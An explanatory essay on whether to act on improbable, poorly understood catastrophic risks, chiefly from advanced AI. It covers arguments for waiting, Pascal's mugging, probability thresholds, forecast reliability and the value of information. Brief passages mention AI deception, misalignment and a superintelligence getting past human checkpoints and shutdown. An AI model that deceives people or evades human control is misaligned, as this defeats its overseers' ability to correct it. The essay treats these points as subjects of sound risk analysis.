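# Whether to worry about a catastrophic risk that is unlikely, unclear and not yet actionable

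## The argument for waiting and the view against it

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large that recovery would be very hard or impossible. Standard examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and large asteroid impacts, and much of the recent discussion has been about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People disagree about how likely such events are, and about what to do when a danger looks improbable, nobody can describe it in detail, and nobody has a remedy. Some think concern should wait until the danger is specific enough to act on, while others think a serious danger deserves attention even when it is still unclear how it would happen.

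The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Four meanings of concern

Part of the disagreement is over the word "concern," which can mean believing that a risk is real, feeling worried about it, giving it attention or research, or paying for costly measures against it. A person can easily do one of these without another. A homeowner may buy fire insurance without ever feeling anxious about fire, and many nervous flyers know how rare accidents are but are frightened anyway.

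Asteroids show that a risk can merit some kinds of concern but not others. Astronomers believe that a large one will hit the Earth again some day, and governments pay for telescopes to look for it. But hardly anyone thinks we should be anxious about the danger or keep a fleet of interceptors ready to launch. Two people who agree on all of this could still disagree about whether we should be "concerned about asteroids" if they mean different kinds of concern.

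### Unlikely, unclear, or with nothing to be done

The dangers in this dispute tend to be unlikely, to have an unclear threat model, and to be not yet actionable. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about, from its cause to the damage. A risk is actionable if someone can name a step that would reduce it. Each property can occur without the other two, and each gives a different reason for waiting.

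An asteroid a kilometre or more across hits the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years, so the chance of an impact in any one century is about one in 5,000. That is unlikely, but how it would do harm is clear, and people can act to prevent it. Astronomers can search the sky for asteroids, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft shifted the orbit of a small one by crashing into it.

AIDS in early 1983 was the reverse. Nobody had yet established the cause, so the threat model lacked a central part. But the disease was already killing people, so its probability was not in doubt, and people could take useful steps against it. In March, US health officials advised people at high risk not to give blood.

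The Sun is an example of a danger that nobody can usefully act on this century. It is slowly growing brighter and will make the Earth too hot for life in about a billion years. Astrophysicists are close to certain of this and understand why it will happen.

Whether a risk is actionable depends on what people know at the time. In 1900 nobody could have named a way to deflect an asteroid, although the asteroids were the same as they are today.

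Lead time is the time between deciding to act and the response taking effect. Warning time is the time between a recognised sign of danger and the harm. A town below a river can fill sandbags in a day, and a forecast gives three days' warning, so the town can safely wait for the forecast. A flood barrier may take ten years to build, and no forecast of a particular storm comes that early.

If preparation takes time L and the warning sign appears time W before the catastrophe, people who wait for the sign will be ready in time only if L is no greater than W. If L is greater, someone has to decide to prepare at least L − W before the sign appears, on weaker evidence than the sign would have given.

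### The argument for waiting

With these terms in hand, the case for leaving a vague danger alone runs as follows.

1. The chance of the catastrophe is small.
2. Nobody knows a useful step to take against it.
3. More will be known later, so later measures will be better aimed.
4. Warning will come in time for a response.
5. Concern now costs something: money, attention, peace of mind, or the benefits of whatever it holds back.
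6. So concern should wait.

The low probability of harm, the lack of a remedy and the cost all weigh against acting today. The claims that knowledge will improve and that warning will come in time are meant to show that waiting is safe, and perhaps better than acting now. The argument depends heavily on the warning, because better knowledge is of little use if it arrives at the same time as the harm.

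The strength of the argument also depends on the kind of concern it is used against. It is strongest against expensive measures, where all five premises apply. It works fairly well against worry, since worry without a remedy is mostly just unpleasant. It is weaker against research, because research is one way to find the missing remedy. It has almost no bearing on belief. A danger is no less real because thinking about it takes effort or because nobody can stop it, so only the premise about the small chance is relevant to whether people should believe in it.

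Careful defenders of waiting often respect these distinctions. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, judged that AI capable of threatening humanity was remote and that there was "plenty of time" to prepare. It advised policymakers and researchers with limited resources to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. It also repeated a remark that the AI researcher Andrew Ng reportedly made in 2015, comparing such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But it supported continued research on misalignment, meaning AI systems that do something other than what their developers intended, and expected protective measures to become necessary eventually. It therefore accepted that there was a risk and supported some research on it, while putting off worry and costly measures.

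The advice rested on a forecast, and the forecast has aged badly. In July 2025 Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. They now do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. (Meta, which develops AI, is a Brookings donor, as the page discloses.)

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, the economist Robin Hanson puts more weight on what people will know later. He argues that people have usually controlled technologies by knowing their details, and that money invested now will pay for more analysis later.

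*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs arguments from interviews, opinion pieces and blogs as explicit premises. One of them, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, bears on the premise about warning. It concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The argument is that before such a system could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, advises against building a doomsday computer in the first place.

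Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists, since a system that outdoes people at planning and persuasion might well get past them. The two camps are closer than they sound on the checkpoints that come before then. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause in AI development, can be read as an attempt to use one. But someone has to be watching for a checkpoint in order to use it, which already involves some concern about the risk.

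The popular version of the premise about cost is the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from the harm AI does today, and that this suits AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues find this largely unsupported, though they allow that some trade-offs exist. One of their examples is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the finding does not come from a neutral party. It also does not address other costs, such as those of a rule that slows a useful technology.

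### The view against waiting

The view against waiting does not require a high chance of catastrophe. It starts from the observation that a danger can be both unclear and grave. People may describe a harm poorly because they know little about it, but that does not make it less damaging. In 1983, for example, the incomplete account of AIDS did not indicate how many people the disease would kill.

Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, applies this to human extinction in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He argues that extinction is so bad that it deserves special attention "if only to make sure" that its probability is infinitesimal, and he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. This moves the burden of proof onto those who would wait. They can fairly reply that nobody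 could meet that burden for every catastrophe someone can imagine. Bengio answers that AI stands out from other imaginable catastrophes because its capabilities have risen steadily for decades and nobody yet knows how to ensure that a system smarter than people would behave as its makers intend.

A second reason is that laws, regulators and treaties take many years, perhaps decades, to put in place, and nobody knows when the most dangerous systems will arrive. Bengio recalls that before ChatGPT came out, most AI researchers, himself included, thought systems with its abilities were decades away. If specialists can be that wrong about their own field, a plan that relies on them to see trouble well in advance could easily fail. Forecasts have also predicted advances too early, and Brookings quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's complaint that the field has a long history of over-optimism. Errors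 in both directions make the warning time uncertain, which is a bigger problem for a response that takes years to prepare than for one that people can improvise in a week.

Finally, looking into a danger is itself an action, so the premise that no useful step is known holds only if research does not count as a step. People with no remedy can still ask whether the supposed mechanism would work, what signs would come before the harm, and which responses would take longest to prepare. The premise that more will be known later has a similar weakness, because it often depends on somebody doing the research. Astronomers have a catalogue of large asteroids today, for example, because they searched for them.

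A case for early work can therefore begin without a date or a detailed mechanism. Scott Alexander's *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work* opens with the premises that humanity, if it survives, will eventually create human-level AI, that progress will then continue far beyond that level, and that human existence will eventually depend on the goals of such an AI. "Eventually" could mean ten years or two hundred, so a defender of waiting can accept all these premises and still ask why work should start now. The answer has to rest on how long preparation takes or on the value of investigating early.

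Both sides can agree that a danger is improbable and poorly understood. They disagree about whether understanding will come by itself as the technology develops, whether warnings will come early enough to prepare, and whether people will survive their first mistake to learn from it.

### How people argue about AI risk

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) provides some evidence on how often each of these arguments appears in real debate. It draws on transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of interviews, often two or three hours long, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. The researchers used language models to break what each guest said into a conclusion and its premises, including unspoken ones. In the December 2025 version, two models did this separately and a third compared and merged their answers. A September 2026 revision covers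 episodes 1 to 493 and contains 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, 209 of them on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

The researchers sorted the arguments about existential risk under five questions, one of which is whether precaution is premature or already overdue. They placed 19 optimistic arguments and 13 pessimistic ones under that question. The table lists the main ones, along with three related arguments that they placed under the question of how fast AI can advance. The last column matches each argument to the case for waiting.

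| Argument | Speakers | Bearing on the case for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 | The chance is small |
| Other catastrophes are more credible; AI takeover is speculative or distant | 5 | The chance is small; concern has costs |
| Fear of doom holds back progress and crowds out real harms | 4 | Concern has costs |
| Claims of doom are invalid speculation | 2 | No sound estimate of the chance exists |
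| The date is distant or very uncertain, so AI risk is less urgent | 2 | No useful step now; more known later |
| AI will improve gradually, and developers will add safeguards as they learn | 2 | More known later |
| Physical limits slow AI down, so society can see early signs and respond | 2 | Warning will come in time |
| Complacency and denial delay safety work | 6 | Against waiting |
| The first failure may be final, so waiting is too late | 3 | Against waiting |

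The same person may appear in several rows, so adding up the counts does not give the number of people. The counts are also small, and one interviewer chose all the guests. In the 2025 version, about 88% of the speakers on AI risk were men, and academics and technology executives made up more than 60%. The figures are good evidence that well-placed people use these arguments, but a poor guide to how common the arguments are among the public. Still, every premise of the case for waiting has at least one supporter. The argument from a distant date combines several of these premises: if the danger is centuries away, action now is unlikely to affect it, and later generations will be better placed to deal with it.

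Truong and colleagues also compared pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, looking for the first point where the reasoning behind them conflicted. Across 7,477 pairs on existential risk, that point was a belief about cause and effect in 40% of cases, a forecast in 26%, a matter of present or past fact in 19%, and a judgment about what is good or bad in only 11%. On this evidence, people who would wait and people who would not mostly want the same things but disagree about how AI works and what it will do next.

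## When a risk is too unlikely or too uncertain to count

The case for waiting starts by assuming that the chance of catastrophe is small. That supports waiting only if some dangers are unlikely enough to ignore however bad they would be, but the standard method of weighing chances against harms has no such cut-off.

### Expected value and Pascal's mugger

The method is to compare the options' expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay on a website about utilitarianism, gives the example of two charities. One saves one life for certain, and the other has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second will probably save nobody, but it saves ten lives in expectation, so anyone who goes by expected value will choose it.

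Harms work the same way. If there is a 1% chance of a disaster that kills all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, the expected toll is about 80 million, roughly the number who died in the Second World War. By this reasoning, a 1% chance is well worth reducing even if we ignore future generations.

The problem with comparing options by expected value is that the same reasoning applies however small the probability is. A charity with one chance in 10²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives also saves ten in expectation, so by that measure it is better than saving one person for certain, which most people find absurd.

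*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the absurdity with a story. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had coined the name two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal refuses because he thinks larger promises are less likely to be kept. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so he would break even if the mugger promised 10 quadrillion happy days. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal now expects to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one, finds no error in the calculation, and hands over the wallet.

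Pascal might have held out by insisting that the more the mugger promised, the less he believed him, as was the case when the mugger offered money. That defence works less well against *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later version in which the mugger wants a pint in a present-day pub. Here the mugger appeals to realistic guesses about how an everyday act might, with an infinitesimal probability, affect the future of humanity, so he doesn't need to claim magical powers.

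Stories like these make people suspicious of any argument in which the size of a harm makes up for its tiny chance. The size deserves some suspicion too. Arguments about human extinction often count everyone who might ever live, which makes the loss astronomical. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper, tests this with a simple model in which each century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which at a risk of 20% is only four times the value of one century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f*, while leaving later risks unchanged, adds *fv*. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because the survivors face the same danger as before in the next century.

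The gain from reducing the risk is larger if later centuries are more valuable than this one, and it can be enormous if the risk will soon drop to a very low level, though the paper finds little support for expecting such a drop. In the simple model, cutting the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, which may be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty. So arguments like the mugger's may fail for extinction even on their own terms. This doesn't affect the argument from a 1% chance of eight billion deaths, which doesn't depend on an astronomical future.

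### Ignoring small chances

The most direct way to deal with the mugger is to ignore him. A de minimis threshold is a probability below which a risk may be ignored. Regulators use such thresholds because nobody has time to examine every conceivable hazard. US food regulators, for example, have long treated a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer as negligible.

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this view in 2019 and named it "Nicolausian discounting", as Beckstead and Thomas recount in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). After Bernoulli, the naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000. This was roughly the chance that a man of fifty-six would die within the day, and healthy men of that age did not worry about it.

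The philosopher Petra Kosonen calls the view probability discounting. It protects people from muggers, and some of its supporters hope that it also undermines longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally. Kosonen (2023) concludes in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that it does not.

Whether a risk falls below the threshold can depend on which probability someone compares with it. A catastrophe may have a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening, while a single donation has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it. The donor might dismiss the second figure as negligible. But a million such donors might together have a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing the catastrophe, and a government deciding for all of them faces that combined probability.

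The risks themselves raise a similar problem. Suppose a country has 1,000 laboratories, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of starting a deadly pandemic this year, and an inspector who ignores any risk of one in a million or less. The inspector passes every laboratory, but the chance that at least one of them starts a pandemic is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%, which is about a thousand times the inspector's threshold.

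Anyone can use the same arithmetic to make a danger seem too unlikely to count. They can divide "a pandemic starts in a laboratory" into many possibilities, each specifying a particular room, day and virus, and each will be extremely unlikely. One problem with ignoring improbable possibilities, according to Barrington (2022) in *Deontological decision theory*, is that what people ignore depends on how they describe the world. Another is that once a danger's probability falls below the threshold, people no longer care how small that probability is or how bad the outcome would be. A third is that they refuse every bet on the possibility, whatever the odds, because they treat it as impossible.

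The obvious fix is to add up the probabilities of every route to the same harm and compare the total with the threshold. This deals with the laboratories, but someone still has to decide which harms to group together, and a wider group leaves fewer risks that anyone can ignore. The group might be pandemics from laboratories, all pandemics, or every way a million people could die in a year.

Whether a risk is small depends on the period it covers, because risks add up over time. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 every year, and each year is independent of the last, the probability of getting through a century without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. A government that looked only one year ahead at a time would miss this larger risk. If the chance is one in a million a year, the total for the century is only about one in 10,000.

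### Why no rule for tiny probabilities is free of cost

The threshold has a deeper problem even when risks are added up properly, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a series of bargains with the devil. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks like a good deal because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a tenth of a percent. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

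Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles has at least one of three unwelcome properties:

- It is **reckless**: for any sure thing, however good, and any chance, however tiny, there is a prize big enough to make the gamble better.
- It is **timid**: at some point even a slight fall in the chance of winning is too much, however large the prize becomes.
- It is **non-transitive**: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

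The proof uses the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, a bigger prize can always make up for a slightly lower chance. Enough slight reductions will bring the chance down from certainty to any level, however low. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the sure thing at the start, so the theory is reckless.

Expected value is reckless whenever there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. A reckless person will pay muggers, and will also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however slim, to any certain finite reward. The St Petersburg gamble raises another difficulty. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 units if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected winnings are 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, which is infinite. The gamble is therefore worth more than any prize it can pay, and a winner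 who goes by expected value would always swap the winnings for another go.

Rules that ignore outcomes below a probability threshold are timid, and the simplest ones fail in ordinary cases. A 50% chance of ten happy years is plainly worth having. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and a person who ignored them all would give the offer no value. "Tail discounting" avoids this by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two extreme ends, except to break ties. It uses the probability of an outcome at least as bad as a given one, so dividing a catastrophe into many less likely versions can't make it negligible.

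Near the threshold, though, tail discounting gives results that are hard to accept, especially for losses. If the threshold is one in a million, a chance just below it of killing everyone on Earth would be no worse than a chance just above it of killing one person. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version either brings back the verdicts it was meant to prevent or leads to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context does not help.

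Another timid approach caps value, so that beyond some point more good adds almost nothing. The importance of helping people on Earth would then depend on how much good there already is in distant galaxies, which seems irrelevant.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, treats decision theory as a tool that people can reasonably set aside when it gives bad results. Most people do roughly this when faced with the mugger. This approach doesn't settle which real dangers are enough like the mugger's offer to be handled the same way.

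The probabilities in these paradoxes are tiny, which matters for the case for waiting. Pascal gives the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion, and the devil's last ticket has far worse odds. At one in 100, tail discounting with any ordinary threshold generally agrees with expected value. So someone who wants to set a danger aside as too unlikely needs evidence that its probability is below the threshold.

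### Small estimates and unreliable ones

That evidence is often missing. A lottery ticket's one-in-a-million chance of winning is reliable because anyone can count the tickets. A one-in-a-million chance that a new technology will end civilisation is a guess, and could be wrong by a factor of thousands. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that this kind of uncertainty justifies treating some low probabilities as zero, but an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high.

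Very low estimates are particularly hard to defend. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the model is wrong, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. The first is to point to similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past is much like extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate the risk from a trusted theory. Astronomers can partly do this for asteroids by observing thousands of small impacts and working out how often large ones happen, but no comparable theory exists for AI.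 The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgment and track record.

Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters (people with good records at predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade each other. The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

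Track records do not settle who is right, because they provide almost no evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One reports it exactly, and the other never goes below 1%, which greatly overstates the chance of a one-in-a-million event. Telling which was better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, since people who worry about extinction are more likely to join the communities that forecast it.

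Their conclusion is about what governments may do. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a probability based on a hunch does not provide one. So they would reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible.

This is a strong case against treating any particular figure as a fact. But it gives very little support to the first premise of the argument for waiting, because "the chance is small" is also an estimate and has the same lack of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor largely set aside the reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict people. This political principle has no bearing on how likely extinction is. Bengio puts the burden on the other side, and no survey of forecasters could settle the disagreement,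 because it is about how much evidence a government needs before it takes precautions.

Hickman (2024), who discloses working for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied with a defence of forecasting in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman points out that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but use words like "negligible" that readers interpret differently. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, which raises the question of how much. Numbers also show how opinion shifts as news arrives. On Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion, while some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. The example shows that forecasts can be useful when the evidence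 is mixed, but wars are common enough to learn from, so it does not show that anyone can forecast extinction.

The economist Tyler Cowen made a different argument from uncertainty in a 2023 dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) observed that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific scenario is unlikely. On this view, extinction is one distant possibility among many and should not impress anyone very much.

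Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), takes this to mean that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. He asks readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, traders short of uranium, or long dead, and "they kill everyone" is one item on the list. Nobody would conclude that the chance of that is 1% because the list has 100 entries. As in the laboratory problem, a long enough list makes any item on it look improbable.

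History also doesn't provide a neutral starting estimate. None of a hundred or so major inventions has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor in the human line, which suggests a risk near 100%. Starting from either figure requires an argument for why that comparison is the better one.

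Alexander is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger either. He is less convincing when he says that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Someone who knows nothing about three possible outcomes could just as well give each a third, so the probability depends on how the possibilities are divided. His own 33% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI came from thinking about the subject, not from a rule about uncertainty. Besides appealing to agnosticism, Cowen argued that the benefits of AI are large, that radical change is coming anyway, and that halting AI would not bring back the old stability. Although he objected to being argued into alarm, he supported work on preventing misalignment and had funded some of it.

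### Whether "low probability" is the right description

People also mean different things by "unlikely." Early in 1939, soon after physicists learned that uranium atoms can split, Leo Szilard worried that this could set off a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. He and Isidor Rabi went to see Enrico Fermi. According to Szilard's reminiscences, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it, and that if he had pneumonia and his doctor gave him those odds of dying, he would get excited.

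Fermi and Rabi disagreed about what someone should do on hearing the 10% estimate, not about the estimate itself. Szilard remembered that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi that meant playing the possibility down, and to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. By March, experiments at Columbia University had detected the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. That does not prove the 10% estimate was wrong, since things with a 10% chance happen fairly often.

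Many AI experts now give figures of about that size for some very serious harms. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both averages fell to about 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

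But "catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and nobody would say that recovery from it was nearly impossible. An expert thinking of money could therefore give a high figure without expecting anything close to the end of civilisation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and describe the results as averages of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. They chose 10% as a convenient reference level. They did not ask how likely it is that at least one of the catastrophes will happen, and readers cannot work this out by adding up the figures, because the risks overlap.

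Forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. Much of the gap between these estimates and the survey's probably comes from the definition, but nobody can say how much. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts also apply here, since averaging many people's guesses does not remove a bias they all share. The survey is good evidence that many specialists do not consider serious harm from AI a remote possibility, but it is weak evidence about how likely extinction is.

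The lower estimates of extinction are not obviously negligible either. The superforecasters' median for AI by 2100, 0.38%, is almost twenty times the one-in-5,000 chance of a large asteroid impact in a given century, and such an impact would probably leave survivors. Someone who approves of using telescopes to look for asteroids therefore can't set aside extinction from AI just because its probability is low. They would have to argue that the forecast is worthless, or that no spending on AI risk would be as useful as the telescopes.

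## What can be done about a risk that has no known remedy

The case for waiting also assumes that nobody knows a useful step to take. Sometimes no such step exists, as with the brightening of the Sun, and sometimes nobody has found it yet. People have no plan in either situation, so they can easily mistake one for the other.

Even without a plan, people can usually do something about a risk. They can look for a remedy, watch for signs of the danger, build abilities that would help in many different emergencies, and put off steps they could not undo. Whether any of this is worth the resources it takes depends on the case.

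### "Ought" implies "can"

According to a principle usually credited to Immanuel Kant, "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. A bystander who cannot swim, for example, has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. The philosopher Peter Vranas argues in *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (2007) that the principle follows from the concepts involved, just as being someone's uncle implies being male.

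If no one has a duty to do what they cannot do, a government with no means of preventing a disaster has no duty to prevent it. But a bystander who cannot swim out to a drowning person should still at least shout for help or look for a rope. Similarly, people who lack a remedy can usually look for one. Some political philosophers speak of "dynamic duties", which are duties to become able to do something one cannot do now.

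The word "can" is also ambiguous. Someone who doesn't know a safe's combination is physically able to dial the right numbers, but cannot open the safe on purpose. Similarly, people could carry out many missing remedies if they knew what to do. Their ignorance excuses them for now, though less so if they could easily have learned what to do.

These arguments remove an excuse for not searching for a remedy, but they don't show that anyone has a duty to search. People still need a reason to think the search is worth the effort. Yudkowsky reports an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell that illustrates this reason. If radio signals arrived from space and telescopes picked up an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it right away, even though nobody has a plan for meeting aliens. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who wants to do nothing yet should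 have a schedule showing what to do later and when, and should have spent a couple of hours trying to think of something useful to do now.

This is an easy case because everyone can see the ship and knows when it will land. A defender of waiting can agree about the aliens but reply that most imagined catastrophes are not so plainly visible. It is harder to decide what to do about a threat that probably isn't real.

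### What a study is worth

Suppose a threat has a 1% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 1,000 units if it were. A remedy costs 20 units and would avert 90% of the loss. Buying it today would avert 0.01 × 900 = 9 units of loss on average, which is less than it costs, so people who would rather wait are right to refuse it.

Now suppose a study costing 1 would settle whether the threat is real. In 99 cases out of 100 it isn't, and people spend nothing more. In the other case they buy the remedy and gain 900 − 20 = 880. On average the study returns 8.8, almost nine times its cost, although the remedy is not worth buying today.

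The value of information is how much learning something first is expected to improve a decision's outcome. In *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, Treich (2000) writes it as the average value of the best choice made after learning the facts, minus the value of the best choice made before. Here that is 8.8 minus zero, since the best choice before the study is to buy nothing. Information that could not change anyone's choice is worth nothing by this measure. If the remedy cost 950, for example, nobody would buy it even if the threat were real, so the study would be worth nothing.

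The calculation so far is for a risk that already has a remedy. Suppose instead that the same spending must also find one, and succeeds with probability *r*. The return falls to 8.8*r*, which exceeds the cost of 1 if *r* is above about 11%. The remedy must also come in time. If the chance of that is *q*, the study is worth its cost when 8.8*rq* is greater than 1. If *r* is 50%, *q* has to be above about 23%. If both are 30%, the study is not worth its cost.

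In these terms, "nothing can be done" is a claim that *r* is very low. The lack of a remedy today is some evidence for that, but it is weak evidence if hardly anyone has looked for one.

Real studies also make mistakes. In the original example, a study that detects a real threat 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time returns about 5.1 times its cost. If it raises false alarms 30% of the time, it returns only about 1.1 times its cost. The return also depends heavily on the chance that the threat is real. If that chance were one in a million, even a perfect study of this threat would return less than a thousandth of its cost. Assuming a much larger loss could raise the calculated return enough to justify the study, but that would repeat the mugger's argument.

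Often nobody can say with any confidence that the probability of a catastrophe is 1%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that researchers can still ask which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment, and which measures would work across a range of plausible conditions.

For AI, the closest thing to *r* is how much protection safety research provides, and nobody has measured it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a regulator who wants to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe without delaying any stage of AI development by more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced system would exceed the cap about 57-fold without new safety knowledge, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. That takes 17.2 months if a company devotes all its computing power to it. Development takes 18 months at full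 speed, so the regulator has 30 months at most. The regulator therefore cannot meet both limits if research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as the scenario assumes.

The scenario's percentages are only as reliable as the judgments behind them, which come from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and include a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Whatever the true percentages are, extra time reduces a danger only if people use it to produce protection, so a delay without research may achieve little. Gan also finds that better evidence about how productive the research is would make the same guarantee cheaper for customers, which is a reason to start measuring it early.

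Research that finds no remedy can still give people more time to act. Monitoring can reveal a threat earlier, and preparation can reduce the time needed to respond. If a flood barrier takes ten years to complete, surveys, design and permits might take four of those years and cost little compared with construction. A town that does this work in advance can wait for stronger evidence before it builds.

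Some measurements have to begin before anyone knows how they will be used. Charles Keeling started recording carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, long before governments considered limiting emissions. Within a few years, his readings showed that the level was rising. Later decisions depended on knowing this, although the readings did not provide a way to stop the rise.

### Keeping choices open

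People who do not understand a danger can at least avoid irreversible steps. Treich illustrates the value of doing so with an investment, such as a dam, that costs 500, brings in 200 immediately, and later brings in either 1,000 or nothing, with equal chances. If later income is discounted by 10%, building now has an expected value of −500 + 200 + 500/1.1, or about 155, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours building.

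But suppose the builder can wait until the later income is clear, and build only if it will be 1,000. That plan is worth half of (1,000 − 500)/1.1, or about 227, which is about 73 more than building now. This difference is the option value, the value of keeping the choice open until more is known. It would disappear if the builder could recover the 500 after bad news, or if the builder learned nothing by waiting.

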